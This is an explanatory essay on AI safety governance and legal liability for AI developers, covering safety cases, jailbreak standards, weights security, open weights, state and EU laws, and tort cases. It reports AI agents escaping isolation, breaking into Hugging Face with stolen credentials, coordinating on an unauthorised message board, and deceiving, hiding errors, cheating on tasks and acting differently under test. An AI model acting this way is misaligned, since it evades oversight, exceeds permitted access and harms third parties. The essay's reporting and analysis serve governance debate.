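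The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research group, thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. Both can be right, because a promise to stop gives little protection if the company would abandon it as soon as a rival caught up, but people who took a job or supported a policy because of that promise have still been misled. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

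### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power have written them for decades. For a language model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that safeguards stop people from extracting it. Each of those claims needs its own evidence, such as test results or records of failed attempts to bypass the safeguards.

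Weak tests favour release under a threshold, because a model needs extra safeguards only once tests give reason to think it dangerous. Under a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so weak tests leave the argument incomplete and favour delay.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

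OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the precautions change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet and the company's own code, so OpenAI relies more on training, filters and monitoring. Public release gives access to people who actively want to do harm.

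A safety case has to cover how quickly a developer can stop a model as well as how it monitors the model, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

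### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI judged that the model's conduct was not reliable enough, and did not cite a new ability to help attackers. A framework based only on dangerous abilities could therefore have missed the problem.

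The journalist Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with a costly decision to scrap the model but thinks no private company should have to make that decision. Customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and trailing companies have even stronger reasons to take risks. Jackson also mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may exaggerate what it would do outside one, but the institute's researchers still found it worrying.

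The decision also delayed OpenAI less than the word "shelve" suggests. OpenAI planned to keep building on the same base model, and it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A delay of a few weeks is consistent with a company finding and repairing a problem, but also with a company training a model until it passed the tests. Outsiders can tell which happened only if they can examine the model themselves.

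OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

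### A minimum standard for safeguards

Frameworks leave each company to decide how strong its filters should be. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has proposed a minimum for every company. Its standard, set out in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), is that no widely known or easily found jailbreak should reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In the paper's tests, safeguards differed widely between companies.

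The standard is deliberately low and leaves out more sophisticated attacks that adapt to a particular model, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. But a developer that fails it has little excuse, since competitors already use publicly described defences that would have been enough. The main recommendation is to have several independent checks, on users' requests, the model's reasoning and its answers, so that one failure does not let everything through. Developers also need a common minimum because attackers blocked by one model can try another, which no company can prevent alone.

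### Checking who the customer is

A hospital's security team and a criminal may send a model the same request. A filter that checks only the request must block both or allow both, while a developer that knows its customers can treat them differently. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and to approved life scientists through a model called Rosalind. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for particular defensive tasks.

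Identity checks work best when required only for the most dangerous help, because they would be a heavy burden on someone who wants a cooking recipe. Even for dangerous requests they are far from foolproof, as the biologists showed by hiding their locations from Anthropic. An approved organisation may also employ someone with bad intentions. The checks are hardest on independent researchers and small laboratories, which may be honest but have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

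Developers often can't check the final user, because other firms build products on their models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, sensibly suggest that each organisation should handle the risks for which it has much better information or opportunity than the others. A firm that sells a security tool should check its customers, because it knows them. The developer can compare activity across many such firms, so it should look for patterns that no single firm could see.

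### Monitoring and reporting misuse

Filters act on one request at a time, so they can miss a project that someone divides among many sessions, as the Yemeni weapons group did. OpenAI therefore also has AI agents and human reviewers look afterward for customers engaged in cyberattacks or biological misuse. They can combine evidence from several accounts.

Closing an account doesn't stop the customer from using another developer's model. Warning other developers would prevent that, and warning the police might prevent an attack that no longer requires a model. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for violent content but judged that there was no credible and imminent threat, so it did not contact the police. The following February the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

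That case seems to support a lower threshold for reporting, but a lower threshold would also send the police more reports about harmless people. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the owners are planning an attack. If it reports them all, 999 of every 1,000 reports will concern someone harmless, and the police may miss the one about a real plan. A developer should probably report a user who names a target, a date or a weapon they already have, and have a trained person review the other flagged accounts.

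### Protecting the weights

These measures depend on keeping the weights secure, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the measures. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and judged that nobody could yet reach the highest.

A large model's size makes its weights easier to protect from theft. When Anthropic strengthened its security in 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy that in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need three months at one megabit per second. The slower transfer gives the company much longer to notice the theft. The limit hardly affects customers, because the answers they receive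 are short pieces of text.

Such limits don't stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers to copy some of its ability. OpenAI looks for customers who do this. In July, OpenAI's own models escaped during a test by moving from machine to machine through the research network until they reached the internet, so a skilled intruder might be able to find a way in from the internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now asks governments to legally require developers, the services that run models and the companies that build on them to secure their systems.

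### Disclosing incidents

Aircraft operators have to report near-crashes, so other airlines learn from them. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by unreleased models, including hiding errors and misusing login credentials, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Under its new policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. But Jackson reports that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials after its agents got into Australian government medical data.

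Voluntary disclosure also makes companies that report incidents look worse than those that stay silent. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported that a model had escaped its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Their rivals may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. A law requiring all developers to report these incidents would remove the disadvantage.

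### The case for and against open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these tools, since it can't recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. If it finds a dangerous ability a month later, it can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch.

Publishing a model's weights also has large benefits. Researchers can look inside the model and repeat one another's experiments without asking a company's permission. A hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient records on site. Defenders can use it on real malware when hosted models refuse, as Hugging Face did in July. Open weights also limit the power of a few companies and of the governments that regulate them. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, and customers could no longer use them. No order can take away weights that people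 have already downloaded. This protects honest users when a government overreaches, but it also lets criminals keep using a model that a government has good reason to withdraw.

In July 2024 the US government cautiously favored openness in a report on open-weight models, which President Biden's executive order on AI had required. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, examined how much danger these models added compared with closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models, so it recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act.

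That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024. The best open-weight models in late 2026, which come from Chinese developers, are far more capable. They are some months behind the best closed models, but that does not make them less dangerous. If a closed model gains the ability to break into hospitals in April and open models are eight months behind, anyone can download that ability in December. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Six months have now passed since that prediction.

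The gap therefore determines how long a head start a closed release can give. It also weakens the case for keeping an ordinary model closed, because publishing it adds little risk once people can download an equally capable one. The hard decision falls on whichever developer would be first to publish a dangerous ability. That developer should wait, because it can still publish the model later but can't take it back once published. Waiting has drawbacks, especially for researchers at poorer institutions, and a company could use safety as an excuse to protect its sales forever. A fair compromise would be to offer the model as a hosted service first, give outside researchers deep access to it, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare or equivalent models are available.

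Filtering training data may also make published weights safer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model performed normally on other subjects, and extensive retraining on the missing material did not easily restore the knowledge. However, the model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question. The method is promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It would be much harder to apply to cybersecurity, where Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to its general ability to understand and change software.

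### Duties that are now law

Three laws now require parts of this list. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, was the first American law of its kind. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of a code of practice describes one way to meet them.

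| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue | Developers that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
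| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report to a new state office | Assess and reduce serious risks before release; protect the weights; send the EU's AI Office a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
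| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary code; the AI Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |

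Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act forbids a company to release a dangerous model. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Both laws instead require a company to keep the promises in its own framework. Enforceable promises are an improvement over unenforceable ones, but enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

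A gap in California's incident rule became visible within months. The rule mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work isn't finished. An obvious fix would be to require a report whenever a model gets out of a test and into someone else's computers, even if no one is hurt.

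The European rules go further. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to continue with a model only if it has found the serious risks acceptable, and it must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. California's maximum fine is $1 million, while the EU's would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue.

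Large developers can meet many of these duties with the same documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both SB 53 and the EU rules. But being based somewhere with strict rules does not guarantee that a company is careful. The French developer Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and xAI.

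The American laws may also change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, although an executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. OpenAI now says it wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Until then, it is supporting further bills in California, including one on independent safety assessments and another on safeguards against biological threats.

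## Legal liability when a model is misused

The safety laws in California and New York let the state fine a developer, but they don't compensate victims of an attack. Victims have to sue, usually under tort law, the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs. They can sue the attacker, but attackers often have no money or live abroad, so lawyers look for a defendant who can pay.

Suppose a customer uses a developer's hosted agent to break into a hospital's network and shut down its equipment, and a patient dies. The patient's family could bring several kinds of claim against the developer, which differ in what the family must prove and in how far the customer's crime protects the developer from liability.

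### Five claims against a developer

In a negligence claim, the family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of reasonable care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused the death. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The customer's crime doesn't defeat the claim if the developer's conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. But judges can rule before trial that a whole class of defendants has no duty. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

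Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual modern test, a family suing over a death must prove that releasing an AI agent created a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone involved took reasonable care, that releasing it was not a common activity, and that the release caused the death. A criminal customer isn't taking reasonable care, so a danger that comes only from such customers doesn't meet the test.

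Products liability covers harm from defective products. The family must show that the agent is legally a product rather than a service, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the death. A crime doesn't always defeat the claim, because makers have to plan for some foreseeable misuse, but the agent isn't defective just because a criminal found it useful. A filter much weaker than those of competing developers might count as a defect. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a company's chatbots as products in an early ruling, and the company later settled the case.

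Negligent entrustment applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to hurt others with it. The supplier should therefore have expected the customer's crime. It is hard to prove what a developer knew about a particular customer, but the claim would be easy to make against a firm that kept serving a customer after its records showed the customer's repeated break-ins.

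A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safety. Governments bring most public nuisance cases, and they usually ask a court to stop the dangerous conduct. They don't have to prove that it injured a particular person. Courts disagree about whether a company that sells a lawful product is responsible for a nuisance that criminals create with it.

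### Gun makers and the 2005 immunity law

Victims of shootings have tried most of these claims against gun makers. Strict liability claims nearly always failed. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court said the danger has to be part of the activity itself, whereas the danger in selling a gun comes from what the buyer may do with it. Maryland's highest court made an exception that year for cheap, unreliable handguns that it considered useful mainly for crime, but the state legislature overturned the ruling in 1988.

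Makers of dual-use goods have also had some success in court. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, finding that the company could not have foreseen the crime. AI developers would find this defence harder to use, since they publish reports on how criminals misuse their models.

Starting in 1998, dozens of American cities and counties sued gun makers, often for public nuisance, accusing them of supplying dealers who sold guns into the illegal market. Some courts let these cases proceed. In 2005 Congress stopped most of them with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm from someone else's unlawful misuse.

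The Act has six exceptions. Victims can sue a seller for negligently entrusting a gun to a dangerous person or for breaking a safety statute. They can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. They can also sue over a defective gun, unless someone fired it in a deliberate criminal act. The other exceptions cover breaches of contract or warranty, suppliers convicted of knowingly providing a gun for a crime, and enforcement by the US Attorney General.

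Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for lawyers who sue the gun industry, describes successful cases. In 2012 a mother begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun anyway, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim for negligent entrustment. In January 2026 a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart over a gun it had sold to an employee who showed obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication.

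Everytown Law, part of a gun-control group, emphasises the Act's exceptions but acknowledges that the Act has led courts to dismiss some good cases. Manufacturers are harder to sue successfully than shops that met the buyer. Remington's insurers did pay $73 million in 2022 to families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims, after the families argued that the company's advertising had broken a state consumer law. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold gun makers responsible for cartel violence.

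Treating AI developers like gun makers would make them less accountable under American civil law, although people who compare AI to a weapon usually want the opposite. If the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act covered AI, the family of someone harmed by a misused model could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence. They would have to show that the developer had reason to know the customer was likely to misuse the model, or that it knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing it. Congress has not given explosives makers the same immunity, so a product doesn't get this protection just by being a weapon. The weapon comparison therefore doesn't determine how much liability developers should have, and a company seeking protection could cite gun law as a precedent.

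### Negligence or strict liability

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only one of these claims that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Ramakrishnan thinks it should remain the main basis for suing them. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability and for punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's compensation.

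Ramakrishnan objects to a general rule of strict liability mainly because developers would have to pay for misuse that results simply from a model being useful. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's digital wallet. Another is a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal's malicious software reaches many more computers. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay in either case.

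Strict liability can lead developers to refuse useful requests, because they receive only part of the benefit their models produce. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for code that tests a network's security. Their tests are worth $100,000 in total, but most of this goes to members of the public whose data is now safer, and the developer earns only $1,000. One of the 1,000 misuses the code and does $20,000 of damage. Society is $80,000 better off if the model answers, but under strict liability the developer would pay $20,000 to earn $1,000, so it would train the model to refuse all 1,000 people. Under negligence, it would pay only if it had been careless, for instance by ignoring a cheap way to spot the criminal.

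Weil responds that governments should subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change decisions like this one. Even a developer with a large government grant would lose $19,000 by answering these requests, so it would still refuse. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would help, but it would be very hard for a government to run.

A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. If a model's ability to attack a power grid autonomously is abnormally dangerous, they would have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code is too, and then in simple code. He thinks they could decide only by asking how much risk each ability creates and whether there is a good reason to release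 it, which are the same questions they would ask in a negligence case.

This is convincing for cybersecurity but less so for detailed help with pathogens, which far fewer honest people need.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts look for a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent some kind of behaviour in a model, there may be no such precaution, and a developer could release the model anyway and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing it can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent.

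Weil also argues that negligence claims will often fail on causation. The patient's family would have to prove both that the developer skipped some safety tests and that those tests would have led it to fix the agent or hold it back. This is difficult when even experts can't trace how a model reached a decision. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless, as they did for workers with cancers caused by asbestos. If a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person, he would also let a jury infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless.

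Ramakrishnan has the better argument about most misuse by customers, but it relies on judges extending older doctrines to a new technology. Until they do, many victims will settle for less than their claims are worth, because they can't afford experts or can't risk an uncertain ruling.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Neither rule works well for a harm so large that the developer could not pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $50 billion harm by 1 in 1,000. It prevents 1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But a company that can pay only $10 billion would go bankrupt and pay no more than that. For its owners, the precaution saves only 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million in expected liability, which is less than it costs, so they would skip it.

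Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often gives such a company a better incentive, because a careful company owes nothing. Suppose a $20 million precaution lowers the chance of the harm from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the company's expected bill from $30 million to $20 million, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, it cuts the bill from $30 million to zero, because a court would find that the company had taken reasonable care, so the precaution is worth buying.

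This advantage depends on courts judging reasonable care accurately. It also disappears if the precaution would cut the risk to zero, say from 1 in 1,000, because the company would then save $10 million under either rule. And it comes at the victims' expense, since they receive nothing if the harm happens despite the precaution.

Weil's punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident revealed that a developer had been risking something much worse, the court would add a charge for the part of that risk the developer could not have paid for. In the example, this part is 1/1,000 × $40 billion = $40 million. Suppose the same precaution would also prevent a smaller accident that otherwise has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. Punitive damages of $400 million for that accident would add $40 million to the company's expected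 savings from the precaution, making it worth $50 million to the company, the same as to society.

The arithmetic of basing punitive damages on a disaster that could have happened works, but someone would have to estimate that disaster's probability and cost. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, so an accident that did $5 million of damage could hardly support an award of $400 million.

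Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. If the company had to carry $50 billion of cover and the insurer set the premium according to the risk, taking the precaution would reduce the premium by about $50 million. The insurer would have to be able to estimate the risk, check that the company has taken the precaution, and pay the claim. Ramakrishnan thinks misuse of a general model is hard to insure because it can take so many forms. A single insurer would also be unlikely to offer anything near $50 billion of cover.

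The liability rules for nuclear power offer a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, they all contribute to a shared fund. Their total liability is capped at about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to check on one another. With the same cap, though, it would leave victims or taxpayers to cover $34 billion of the harm in the example.

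A developer may also become more reckless once it has caused a disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing a judgment it can't pay has little left to lose, so it might rush to release a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### How liability can discourage safety research

A company that tests its model for dangers creates records of what it finds. If it releases the model and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use those records to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew, and then ask for punitive damages. A company that doesn't test its model has fewer damaging documents. It might seem negligent for not testing, but Ramakrishnan warns that the overall incentive may still be to avoid finding out. This problem is familiar from toxic chemicals, but he considers it especially worrying for AI because society depends so heavily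 on developers to discover what their models can do.

The difficulty of proving causation can also make open-weight release, the riskier method, more attractive to developers. A hosted service keeps logs that may show which model an attacker used, but victims may never be able to trace an attack to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Under negligence, a developer has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a court will find the open release careless, a risk it doesn't face under strict liability.

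Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. He doubts that even these measures would be enough. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks developers urgently need outside supervision before harm occurs, because highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

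### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and relatives of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. They say the gunman spent several months planning the attack with information from ChatGPT, in conversations that covered mass shootings and when the student union was busiest. According to Claims Journal (2026), the relatives accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn the public. CyberScoop reports that they also allege negligence and say ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor" in the harm.

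OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of the cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

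The defence based on factual information is strong for a single question, such as when a building is busy, because thousands of people might ask that for innocent reasons. It is weaker for months of conversations that look alarming as a whole, since OpenAI could have examined them that way. The families also face a question about uplift, because if the gunman would have carried out the same attack using a search engine, ChatGPT's answers may not have legally caused the deaths, however badly its safeguards worked.

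Two other possible defences concern speech. A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The family's lawyers also argue that OpenAI can't rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. They say ChatGPT writes its answers itself and doesn't merely display someone else's words, as Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University* explains. This seems right, at least for text that the model composes.

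A claim for negligent entrustment would require proof that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that this user was dangerous while it kept serving him. Courts would have to decide whether a company "knows" what its software has processed if no employee has read it. The families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, who are also suing OpenAI, have clearer evidence of knowledge, because the company had banned the attacker's account months earlier. But OpenAI stopped supplying that account when it banned it, so the families' better argument may be that the company should have warned the police. American law rarely requires anyone to warn about another person's crimes, although since 1976 California has required therapists to take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten.

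### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it was dangerous. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children addicted. The state is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance. Rohrer (2026), in *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*, reports that the claims also include negligence and product liability.

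The deception claim avoids some of the problems in the families' cases because Florida can focus on what OpenAI told customers and doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any one death. The public nuisance claim is less certain because Florida has to persuade a court that a chatbot with mostly ordinary uses interferes with the public's rights.

Florida said it was making no claims under federal law, but the case still went to federal court, and in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December. The Attorney General is conducting a separate criminal investigation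 (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

The injunction would let one state court decide whether a company may develop its next model. That goes far beyond compensating victims and is closer to licensing than to ordinary tort law.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July.

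*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI has become a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The second is that its safety promises were deceptive, because it knew its models cheated on tasks and hid their misbehaviour. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over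 hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security.

OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The fact that other companies share the problem is a weak defence if OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but it would matter if no developer knew how to do better. The case is less than three weeks old, so these arguments are untested.

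The Hugging Face case differs from the Florida cases because no customer misused the model. OpenAI chose the task, supplied the tools and ran the computers, so it can't argue that a criminal's free choice caused the harm. In this respect, California has an easier case than the families in Florida.

Other parts of the law fit less well. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but an AI agent is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong. Products liability probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. Negligence law covers a company's internal use of its own models, but it usually doesn't compensate for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care that AI agents don't do what would be a crime for a person. California can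 sue for public nuisance and deception without proving Hugging Face's losses.

The case for strict liability is stronger when an AI agent escapes during testing than when someone misuses a model. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. A developer that tests hacking agents likewise chooses to take the risk and controls the containment. Making it pay for escapes wouldn't force its public models to refuse honest customers. But the rule could lead developers to test dangerous abilities less, which would leave everyone less prepared. A sensible version might reduce the payment for developers that had independent experts check the containment beforehand.

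### Bills to extend or limit liability

California's legislature passed a broader liability bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The Attorney General could have sued developers that didn't. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

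During the debate, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued that liability should apply to particular applications but not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption from liability for misuse indefensible. Such an exemption would be hardest to justify for a hosted model, because the developer still controls it.

California has since passed two narrower liability laws. AB 316 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, which could matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Michigan's SB 760 and Florida's SB 482 proposed similar rights for minors, with punitive damages in Michigan and up to $10,000 per violation in Florida. The companion-chatbot measures would not cover a patient's death in a cyberattack.

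The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on products liability. It could settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, but victims of misuse would still need to identify a defect.

The RISE Act, another Senate bill from 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use AI to serve clients, as long as the developer publishes specified information about the model. It would not protect reckless or deliberate misconduct, and it would not affect claims over attacks by criminals. The bill's protection is better for the public than the gun makers' immunity, because developers would have to disclose information in return.

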